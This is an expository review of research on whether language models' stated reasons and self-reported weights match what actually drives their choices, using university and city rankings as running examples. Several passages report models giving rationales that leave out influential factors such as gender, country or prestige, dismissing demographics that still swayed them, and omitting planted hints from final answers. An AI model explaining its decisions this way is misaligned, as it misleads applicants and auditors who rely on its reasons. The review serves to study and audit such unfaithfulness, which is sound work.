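Freedman and Toni could only estimate a model's weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) knew the intended weights because they set them. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 and used these to generate 50 choices. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

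The models learned to choose as intended. Weights estimated from their new choices correlated with the random target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers then told the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

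Common sense cannot explain that result, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Before training, the models' reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never saw those choices when they reported.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights accurately. They supplied the correct weights for half the characters, tested the models on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They also tested whether this training helped with 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine for themselves. The weights behind the models' choices for these new characters are their native weights.

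| Correlation between reported and revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted weights, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted weights, after | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights at a correlation of 0.54, and about 55% at 0.74. Even the trained models would often misreport how much a criterion mattered. The improvement is still large, and it extends to decisions for which the researchers had not implanted weights.

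A model can produce an accurate report of this kind without inspecting its own workings. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to prefer low ceilings may also have trained it to describe the character as preferring them. Reports learned this way would be enough for a practical test of stated weights, but they give little assurance that a model would accurately report weights it acquired in some other way.

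*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models of several sizes and found that a model can learn to make the intended choices without accurately reporting the weights behind them. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had taught the model to report. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned the choices, but their final reports tended to run in the opposite direction. The early slump in the largest model's reports did not appear when the researchers let it reason before answering, so the problem may be less severe for models that normally do so.

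### Common sense and native weights

The native weights are closest to what a study of universities would measure, but common sense could plausibly explain why a model reports them accurately. A model choosing an apartment for a new character probably favors lower rent. It will also probably mention rent when asked what the character cares about, because most people care about rent. Its report would then be correct even if it had no access to what produced the choice. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their Qwen3 models reported better than chance before any training, and they suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

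Such a report can still be useful when a model behaves as most people would expect, but it will fail when the model departs from common sense, for instance by scoring Tsinghua higher in Chinese or by sending Black and White buyers with the same preferences to different parts of Chicago. An applicant or auditor most needs a truthful report in these cases.

The gain from training models to report their weights is harder to attribute to common sense, since the training examples used random weights and could not teach the models what people usually want. But the examples may have taught them how to use the scale. The models had to rate how heavily they weighted each attribute from −100 to 100, and the prompt didn't explain what a negative number meant. A model that avoids noise might answer 80 because noise matters a lot to its choices, while those choices imply a weight of −80. Correcting the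 sign would raise the correlation without making the model better at identifying its preferences. Comparing the absolute values of the weights would show how much of the gain this explains.

A direct test of the common-sense explanation is to ask a second model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model with special access to its own state should report on it better than another model with the same information. In a study of universities, Claude and GPT could each estimate both their own weights and the other's. If GPT described Claude's weights as accurately as Claude did, general knowledge would be enough to explain Claude's accuracy.

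Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. They trained one model to answer questions about its own replies to a prompt, such as what the second character would be or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first, then tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own behaviour than Llama was at predicting it, at 49.4% against 36.6%.

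Models can therefore have information about themselves that another model does not easily learn from examples. However, the ability was weak before training, when GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 32.6% accuracy, close to what it would have achieved by always giving the most common answer. The models also failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would change Llama's answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

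Predicting a choice is also different from explaining it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might internally simulate its reply and then read off the property it was asked about. It could then predict that it will give Kyoto a 7 without knowing whether fees or fame lowered the score. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the result shows access to something outsiders lack, but argue that a model simulating its reply would not be monitoring its own states. They also note that models may report implanted weights by drawing on stored facts about themselves rather than by observing a decision as it happens.

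Atkinson and colleagues compared the internals of 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. In the accurate reporters, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing were more similar to those that mattered for reporting, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08. The two groups' ranges overlapped, so low similarity does not show that a particular model's report is unreliable. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which people who test commercial chatbots rarely have.

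### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgements and explain them using general theories about what usually matters. As Chen summarises the argument, people's reports are accurate when those theories happen to be correct and inaccurate when the real influence is not obvious. Their argument is the common-sense explanation of native weights applied to humans.

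Newer evidence suggests that people know their own weights better than earlier studies indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

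Other people, offered a bonus for accuracy, saw the same choices and tried to estimate the chooser's weights. Their average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers were not just applying general theories or reviewing their own choices as an outsider would. Individual accuracy still ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics measured explained the variation.

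Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models' 0.74 and 0.75 with the human figure of about 0.80, but the calculations differ. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of all the characters. A pooled analysis of the human data gives 0.65 and 0.74 for the two studies of homes and 0.52 for films. By the pooled measure, before training, GPT-4o's reports on implanted weights were about as accurate as people's reports on films. After training, they matched people's reports in the higher-scoring study of homes. However, people described their own preferences after making the choices, while the models described fictional characters' preferences without seeing any choices.

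In the human studies, only 40% of participants combined all the attributes in a weighted sum. The others used shortcuts, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute. According to Morris and colleagues, studies in the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone used a weighted sum. To avoid the same mistake with models, a researcher should also fit shortcuts, such as a price limit followed by a choice based on fame, and prefer one if it predicts new choices better than the weighted sum.

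### Whether a model has one set of weights

Every comparison so far assumes that a model has a reasonably stable set of weights to report. *Alignment Revisited* gives one reason to doubt this. Gu, Wang and Han asked models to endorse a general principle, using ten wordings of each question, and then posed concrete choices in which the principle favoured one answer. They measured the difference between how often a model supported the principle in its general replies and how often it followed it in the concrete choices. Across the questions, this difference averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that supported a principle in nine out of ten general replies but followed it in about half of the concrete choices would have a difference of about that size. The researchers excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it usually declined to commit to a principle.

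In one example, GPT agreed that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the role of a man called Peter, it chose the more attractive woman. In the role of Kate, a woman with the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the less attractive but better-paid man. GPT explained Kate's choice by stability and compatibility and did not mention gender, the only thing that had changed. Compatibility could have influenced Kate's choice without explaining why it differed from Peter's.

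Some of these deviations are weaker evidence of inconsistency. The question about looks and money asked what people prioritise, not what the model would choose. In another example, GPT accepted sacrificing one life to save five but refused to sacrifice two, which is a different trade-off. A model could similarly rate affordability above culture and still choose the more expensive city when the rents are nearly equal. That choice would contradict a strict ranking of principles but be consistent with a weighted sum.

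In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, which included apartments. They gave six models a description of a user's preferences and measured what options were worth to that user in two ways. First, they asked for the highest price the user would pay for an option. They also showed the models two options with prices and asked how much one price would have to change before the user had no preference between them. For example, if a model estimates that the user would pay up to $2,400 a month for one apartment and $2,000 for another, and both rent for $1,900, it should also estimate that the rent on the better one could rise by $400 before the user stopped preferring it.

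The researchers then looked for a set of dollar values, one for each option, that would reproduce all of a model's answers. The values did not have to come from a weighted sum of attributes, so no set of weights could have fitted the answers better. Each model answered every question 15 times, to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. For five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no set of values fitted the answers in any of the nine combinations of subject and user. For Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fitted in four of the nine.

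The size of the misfit matters more than the failure itself, because enough repetition will expose even trivial inconsistencies. The typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels, so weights could summarise a model's judgements of apartments quite well but its judgements of hotels badly. In 2.1% to 12.5% of the pairs, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different options. The study did not compare the models with people, whose valuations also change with the question.

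Weights estimated from A-or-B choices between universities or cities may not explain the scores out of ten that a model gives them. To check, a researcher can have the model score the same invented profiles one at a time, fit an ordinary linear regression to the scores, and compare the two sets of weights. If reputation has 46% of the weight in choices but 25% in scores, a stated weight of 35% is wrong for both formats, even though it is close to their average. The researcher should then judge the model's rationales for its scores against the weights estimated from scores.

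## Testing a stated reason by changing one fact at a time

Revealed weights summarise hundreds of choices, but an applicant usually has one score and one rationale. A counterfactual edit tests that rationale directly: the researcher changes one fact in the prompt, keeps the rest the same and asks again in a new conversation. If the rationale is faithful, the answer should change when the edited fact is one of the stated reasons and stay the same when it is not.

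In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each described by a sentence or two about character and skills. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations referred to traits or skills in 85% of replies and to age in 62%, but never to gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, although none of the facts cited in its explanations had changed.

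### Comparing effect with mention

Matton and colleagues turn this test into a measurement. For each fact, they calculate a causal effect, which is how far the model's answers move when the fact changes, and an explanation-implied effect, which is how often the explanations present the fact as an influence:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_y P_k(y)\ln\frac{P_k(y)}{P_0(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{EE} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} m_k$$

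$P_0(y)$ is the share of replies that give answer $y$ to the original prompt, $P_k(y)$ is the share after the fact takes its $k$-th alternative value, and $m_k$ is the share of explanations that cite the fact in version $k$. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the edit leaves the answers unchanged. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across the facts in a question.

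In this invented example, a model prefers university A to university B in 70% of replies. A researcher edits four facts about A, one at a time, giving each a single alternative value.

| Fact edited | Choices of A and B after the edit | Causal effect | Rationales that cite the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% and 60% | 0.192 | 95% |
| Country | 50% and 50% | 0.087 | 5% |
| Tuition | 68% and 32% | 0.001 | 90% |
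| Climate | 69% and 31% | 0.000 | 10% |

The figure for country is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.087. The rationales often cite reputation, and it does influence the choice. But they hardly ever mention country, which moves the choice by 20 points, and nearly always mention tuition, which moves it by two. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian et al., 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits an influential fact, like country here, and unsound if it cites a fact without influence, like tuition.

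The correlation across the four facts is 0.35. With only country and tuition it would be −1, because two points always lie on a straight line, so the measure is only informative with several facts. Even then, if the model cited every fact a tenth as often, the correlation would still be 0.35, though most rationales would give hardly any reasons. The divergence also doesn't show which way a changed fact moves the model's choice. If higher fees made the model choose A more often, a rationale that counts high fees against A could still score well.

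Researchers should therefore publish the table along with the correlation. For scores out of ten, the change in the average score is easier to read than a divergence, and its sign shows whether the fact moved the score in the direction given in the rationale. For choices, the plain difference in percentages is always finite, whereas the divergence becomes infinite if the edited prompt produces an answer that the original never did, which can easily happen with 50 replies. Switching to differences in percentages lowers the correlation in the example from 0.35 to 0.23.

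### Results on older and newer models

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 medical exam questions about patients, and collected 50 replies to each version of a question. One of the three, GPT-4o, also listed the facts in each question, wrote the edits and judged which facts the explanations cited. The table gives the average faithfulness, with 90% intervals in brackets.

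| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but the individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

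Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". All three models almost always answered that they could not tell, and the two GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, the question became more ambiguous, yet both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. Ambiguity therefore can't have been the whole reason. Mentioning wealth had probably triggered the models' training against stereotyped answers. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now rich. Deleting a fact and replacing it are different tests. A study of universities could include both, for instance by deleting A's country from one prompt and changing it in another.

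Luo and colleagues applied a version of the measure to newer open-weight models. On 100 social-bias questions, faithfulness was 0.78 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.73 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.62 for Gemma 4 12B. These figures are not directly comparable with the older ones, because the study measured effects as differences in percentages and reworded the questions.

Larger recent models can also contradict their stated reasons when one fact is changed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

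### Planted hints

An older version of the test adds something to the prompt that should not matter. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced it and found that models followed cues, such as a suggested answer, without mentioning them in their chain of thought. Two years later, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had swayed the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

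Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 74.8%, far above the earlier 39%. Young attributes this gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the gap isn't good evidence that models have become more open about what influences them.

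Models acknowledged a hint about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Someone who reminds a chatbot that it gave Kyoto a 7 last week, then asks for a new score, may get another 7 with new reasons that don't mention the reminder.

Where the acknowledgement appears matters even more to applicants, who mostly read the final answer. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. A test of the rationale applicants see should therefore use the final answer and report the chain of thought separately.

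Researchers also need to define "mention" before they start. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search counted 74.4% of them as mentioning the hint, and keywords combined with a panel of models counted 82.6%. A single model with a stricter standard, that the answer had to depend on the hint, counted 69.7%. A study of universities would have to decide, for example, whether "graduates can easily stay and work" counts as mentioning the country.

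Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because when a model ignores a hint, there is no influence for its rationale to report. Tests that change an ordinary fact, such as tuition, avoid this problem. A good adviser should respond to tuition, so researchers can always check whether the rationale describes that response correctly.

### Searching for factors nobody suspected

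Researchers can only test the facts they think to change. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for facts to test in three decisions: whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student to university. Their results don't show how models rank universities, but the procedure could be adapted to do so.

A language model first reads 30 of the applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might affect the decisions. For each factor, it writes one instruction for adding the factor to an application and another for removing it. A second model discards factors whose edits would also change something else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates. The procedure also drops any factor that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary replies.

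The tested model then decides each application twice, once with the factor and once without. Suppose that out of 1,500 students, it admits 60 only when they have a woman's name and 21 only when they have a man's. The effect is the difference, 39 students, or 2.6 percentage points. Random variation would produce about as many changes in each direction, so a statistical test is used to judge whether a 60-to-21 split is too uneven to be chance. The threshold gets stricter as more factors are tested. Finally, the procedure checks the model's reasoning in the 81 cases where the decision changed, and reports the factor only if the model cited it in at most 30% of them.

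Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models. In university admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B favoured women by 2.7 to 6.0 points without saying so. Both Gemma 3 models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from ethnic minorities by 2.6 to 5.8 points. The search also found factors the researchers had not seen in earlier manual audits of the same kind of decision, such as a formal writing style in loan applications and knowledge of Spanish in job applications. To check the procedure, they gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain factors, and the procedure found 85% of those factors.

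The procedure found no unmentioned factors in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, partly because its filter counts a factor as cited even if the model dismisses it. Grok often mentioned demographics only to call them irrelevant. The procedure misses any dismissed factor that still affects the decision, although a false denial is arguably worse than not mentioning the factor.

The 30% threshold can also exaggerate how often a model leaves out a factor that affected its decision. In loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. The published effect and significance level imply about 350 changed decisions out of 2,500, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were random and an equal number of the 220 were too, religion made the difference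 in only about 90 cases, a quarter of the changed decisions. A model that cited religion in all of those cases and no others would still fall below 30%. Claude's 12.4% is about half of what full disclosure would produce, so it did underreport religion's influence, but by less than the figure first suggests.

A researcher could search for hidden factors in university scores by giving a model 30 university profiles and asking what might affect an adviser's opinion of them. The model might list a coastal location, the founding date or a religious affiliation. Since the output is a score and not a decision that could be reversed, the researcher would then compare average scores with and without each factor.

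### Edits that change more than one fact

Changing one fact in a prompt can change what a model assumes about facts the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, varied the prices of 40 grocery products and asked GPT-4o-mini to supply missing details. At higher prices, it assumed that the customer had paid more last time, that competing products cost more and that the product would keep for longer. When it played the customer, it bought most at mid-range prices, whereas people in a parallel survey bought less as the price rose.

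Tuition could easily work the same way. If the prompt gives A's tuition as £9,000 instead of £30,000, a model may treat A as more affordable but also infer that its teaching is worse. The two effects could nearly cancel out, leaving the two-point change in the table above. The model would then be responding to cost, and its rationales would be accurate in citing it, despite a causal effect of 0.001.

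In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) detect such side effects by asking about something that should stay the same. Here, the researcher would show the model each version of A's profile and ask it to estimate the quality of teaching. If the estimate is lower for the version with the lower fee, the edit has also changed what the model assumes about teaching. The control question has to concern something the model might infer from tuition, because a stable answer about the colour of the library would be little evidence that the edit changed only the fee.

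One remedy is to state teaching quality in the profile. Gui and Toubia warn that stated facts can get more attention than they would in an ordinary request, so a longer profile may change the decision under study. They had more success when they told the model about the experiment, including that only the price varied. This helped predict shoppers' behavior, but it is risky when testing a rationale, because a model told which fact is under test may start to mention it.

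Changing a fact about the applicant raises the same problem. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), changing a user's attitude to risk could also change which colour of phone case the model chose for them. The study treats this as a fair inference when the prompt doesn't specify a colour preference, and tests whether the effect persists when the prompt states that the user has none. A researcher who changes a student's home country should likewise state the student's budget and languages, or the model may infer different ones from the new country.

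Famous names make it almost impossible to change one fact in isolation. A prompt that gives Harvard a tuition fee of £2,000 contradicts the model's training data, and the model may ignore the figure or treat it as a scholarship. Replacing Harvard with another university changes wealth, selectivity and age at once. Some studies reduce the problem by pairing universities carefully. In *Prestige over merit*, an audit of peer review, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) attributed the same papers to authors at Harvard or at Bridgewater State, a little-known university in the same state. GPT-4o-mini gave papers attributed to the less prestigious universities lower quality scores in every field. Keeping the state the same rules out broad geography as the cause, but the universities still differ in much besides prestige.

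Removing a university's name may not hide its identity. Before their main experiment, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could identify the real authors of six out of ten papers even with the names removed, so they had to alter the titles and abstracts. A model could similarly recognize Harvard from a profile that mentions a private university founded in Massachusetts in 1636.

In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) varied prestige and country independently to separate their effects. Four models scored candidates for scholarships, jobs, loans and grants, and the candidates differed only in name and university.

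| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT, 7.76 | UNAM (Mexico), 7.53 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State, 7.47 | Guayaquil (Ecuador), 7.45 |

Averaged over the rows and columns, prestige added 0.19 points and an American location added 0.13. The 0.06-point gap between UNAM and Framingham State was inconclusive. The test also had only one university per cell, so any effect peculiar to MIT is counted as an effect of prestige or country. Including several universities in each cell would make the test stronger, and the same design would suit a study that scores the universities themselves.

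### Facts that matter only in combination

Changing one fact at a time can miss a criterion. Suppose a model treats a university as affordable if it has either low fees or a full scholarship, and A has both. Raising the fees or removing the scholarship has no effect on its own, because the other fact still makes A affordable. A rationale that praises A's affordability would fail both tests, even though changing both facts would cut A's share from 70% to 30%. Running all four combinations solves this problem. Ten facts make 45 pairs, so it makes sense to start with facts that the rationale puts under the same heading.

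A third experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache shows a milder case. Candidates from MIT scored 0.15 points higher than candidates from Guayaquil when both had published in *Nature*, but 0.53 points higher when both had published in a small journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. Changing only the university would therefore have shown either a small effect or one more than three times as large, depending on the journal. Candidates with a *Nature* paper already scored about 8, so their scores had less room to rise, which may explain part of the difference.

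Mayne and colleagues deal with combinations by testing whether a model's explanation helps predict its other answers. They take two similar records from a real dataset, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects, and collect a model's answer and explanation for one. Other models then predict the first model's answer for the second record, with and without the explanation. The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation provides. If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%.

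Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the model family. Explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides. But for the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The result also varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. Choosing a university resembles both in some ways, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for it.

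### How many replies an edit needs

Random variation between replies can hide a real effect. With 50 replies to each version of a prompt, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so the 20-point effect of country in the worked example would barely exceed it. With 200 replies to each version, the margin is about 9 points. Measuring tuition's effect to within two points would take about 4,000 replies to each version.

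Noise can also make a fact seem to affect the answers when it doesn't. As Lin and colleagues point out, the measured distance between two sets of answers is almost never zero, because random differences always count as distance. With 50 replies to each version, a fact with no effect would show an average divergence of about 0.02, which is 20 times tuition's true effect. The simplest control is to run the unedited prompt twice, measure the divergence between the two sets of replies, and distrust any effect no larger than that. Rewording the prompt without changing any facts gives a stricter baseline.

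Matton and colleagues managed with 50 replies by pooling questions, assuming that similar facts have effects of similar size. That assumption would be reasonable for tuition and rent across 30 pairs of universities, but less so if one of the universities is so famous that cost doesn't matter.

Randomness doesn't explain most of the failures, at least for two models. Mayne and colleagues calculated how well a predictor could do if it always knew a model's most likely answer. For Gemma 3 27B, the gain could have reached 91%, but with the explanations it was 35%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 78% and 36%.

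### When an omission counts

A short rationale has to leave something out, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. On three small models, such a test labelled at least 80% of explanations unfaithful. The researchers then sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, this chance reached about 90% with 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Sampling more explanations made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or data tags.

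The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help an applicant much. If every explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a set of 16 would include at least one mention about 90% of the time. An applicant who reads a single reply would still usually see no mention of it.

The importance of an omitted factor depends on how much it moved the choice and what the reader would do with the information. Climate moved the choice between A and B by one point, which is too little to need reporting. Country moved it by 20, and a student who is happy to study anywhere would want to discount that. A study can set a minimum effect, such as ten points, and a minimum rate of mention in advance. Freedman and Toni's removal tests suggest that the same minimum effect should apply to the reasons a model does give, since removing the stated attribute often left the choice unchanged.

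Luo and colleagues respond to omissions by changing the answer to fit the explanation. A second model deletes every fact that the explanation didn't give as a reason, and the first model answers the shortened prompt in a new conversation. On the social-bias questions, this raised Gemma 4 12B's faithfulness from 0.62 to 0.82, though the intervals overlap. It barely changed the faithfulness of Qwen3.5-9B, which gave different facts as reasons each time it answered. For most of the rationales in the worked example, the method would delete A's country but keep its tuition, which the rationales cite but the model barely uses. If A were Kyoto University, the model could still infer the country from the name.

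## Making a ranking follow criteria fixed in advance

Someone who needs a ranking can choose the criteria and weights beforehand, ask the model only for ratings, and calculate the weighted sum in a spreadsheet, rather than work out which criteria the model used. For each university or city, they give the model one criterion at a time, define it, describe what low, middling and high ratings mean, and ask the model to quote the evidence for its rating. They then know the exact weights behind the ranking, although the ratings can still be wrong.

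*Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system of this kind. The model rates every option on every criterion, a formula computes the totals, and the model then writes about each option's strengths and weaknesses. A reader can check that text against the table of ratings. If the model writes that a city won because of safety, the reader can look up how many points safety contributed. Few studies have tried any part of this procedure on universities or cities, so most of the evidence comes from models that grade essays, compare chatbot replies or help plan hospital services.

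### Why it isn't enough to give the model a rubric

A quicker method is to put the criteria in the prompt and let the model produce the total. Research on models that judge chatbot replies suggests that the total may not follow from the criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare pairs of replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. When the researchers tried to predict each verdict from the judge's own five ratings, 26% of the variation was left unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 71% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasoned first, and about 90% for the same DeepSeek model without reasoning.

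Some of that variation may be legitimate. The judges had been instructed to consider which criteria mattered for each subject, so a judge could reasonably give correctness more weight in a maths question than in a poem. This variation would appear unexplained under a single formula for all the questions.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated ratings from weights on a larger scale, with 21 judges and about 50,000 pairs of replies. When two judges preferred different replies, they still agreed 86% of the time on which reply had more of a given quality, such as clarity or detail. That figure excludes two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the replies. The weights that best predicted each judge's choices differed much more between judges than these ratings did.

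Cao and colleagues then compared two ways of making judges follow an outside standard. They either gave the judge a rubric of six criteria or kept its separate ratings and applied new weights to them outside the model. The external weights matched the standard more often than the rubric did for three of four judges, and almost equally often for the fourth. For one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric improved the verdicts but moved the estimated weights further from the intended weights.

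Neither study gave the judges fixed percentages, so a model told that safety counts for exactly 25% might do better. *One for All* (Wang, Zhang and Mu, 2025) tested earlier models on a similar task, grading suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality on several criteria. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet were right only about 60% of the time, while extra training raised the accuracy of smaller open models to about 95%. Current models can do the arithmetic, but their opinions of the cities could affect the scores, so a spreadsheet is a safer way to apply fixed weights.

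### A worked example with three cities

In an example with invented cities and numbers, a user gives jobs 35% of the weight, housing cost 30%, safety 25% and diversity 10%, and defines diversity as the mix of nationalities among residents. A high rating for housing cost means cheap housing.

| | Jobs | Housing cost | Safety | Diversity | Computed total | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
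| Merrow | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.45 | 8.2 |
| Osterby | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7.05 | 7.2 |
| Pell | 5 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.75 | 6.4 |

The last column averages many replies from separate conversations in which the model saw the same facts and weights and gave each city a single score out of ten. Merrow, a famous capital, ranks last by the computed totals but first by the model's own scores.

Giving jobs and diversity more weight than the user asked for could explain only part of Merrow's score. With these ratings, Merrow's total equals 6 plus 1.5 times Osterby's lead over Pell, whatever the weights. The user's weights put Osterby 0.3 ahead, which gives Merrow 6.45. The model put Osterby 0.8 ahead, so if it had applied a single set of weights to these ratings, Merrow would have scored 7.2, one point below its actual 8.2. The extra point could reflect Merrow's fame, an unlisted criterion such as museums,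 or more generous ratings than the model gave when it considered each criterion separately.

With four criteria and only three cities, some set of weights will often reproduce the model's overall scores exactly, even if the model didn't use those criteria. A real check would need perhaps 20 cities and a regression of the overall scores on the ratings for each criterion.

The model didn't have to rate housing cost at all. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), which describes a system for rating texts, leaves the model out wherever a criterion is a measured quantity, such as a word count. Here the user could look up the monthly rent of a typical flat and calculate

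$$r = 10 \times \frac{2500 - \text{rent}}{2000}$$

so that £500 earns a 10 and £2,500 earns a 0. Rents of £1,900, £1,100 and £700 give the ratings in the table. The user should fix the two end points before seeing the results, because a narrower range would make the same difference in rent count for more.

### Who sets the weights

The person who will live with the choice should set the weights, and small changes in them can change the ranking. If the user shifted 7.5 percentage points from jobs to housing cost, Osterby and Pell would tie at 7.05, and any larger shift would put Pell first. A user who can't decide whether to weight jobs at 35% or 25% should treat the two cities as equally good.

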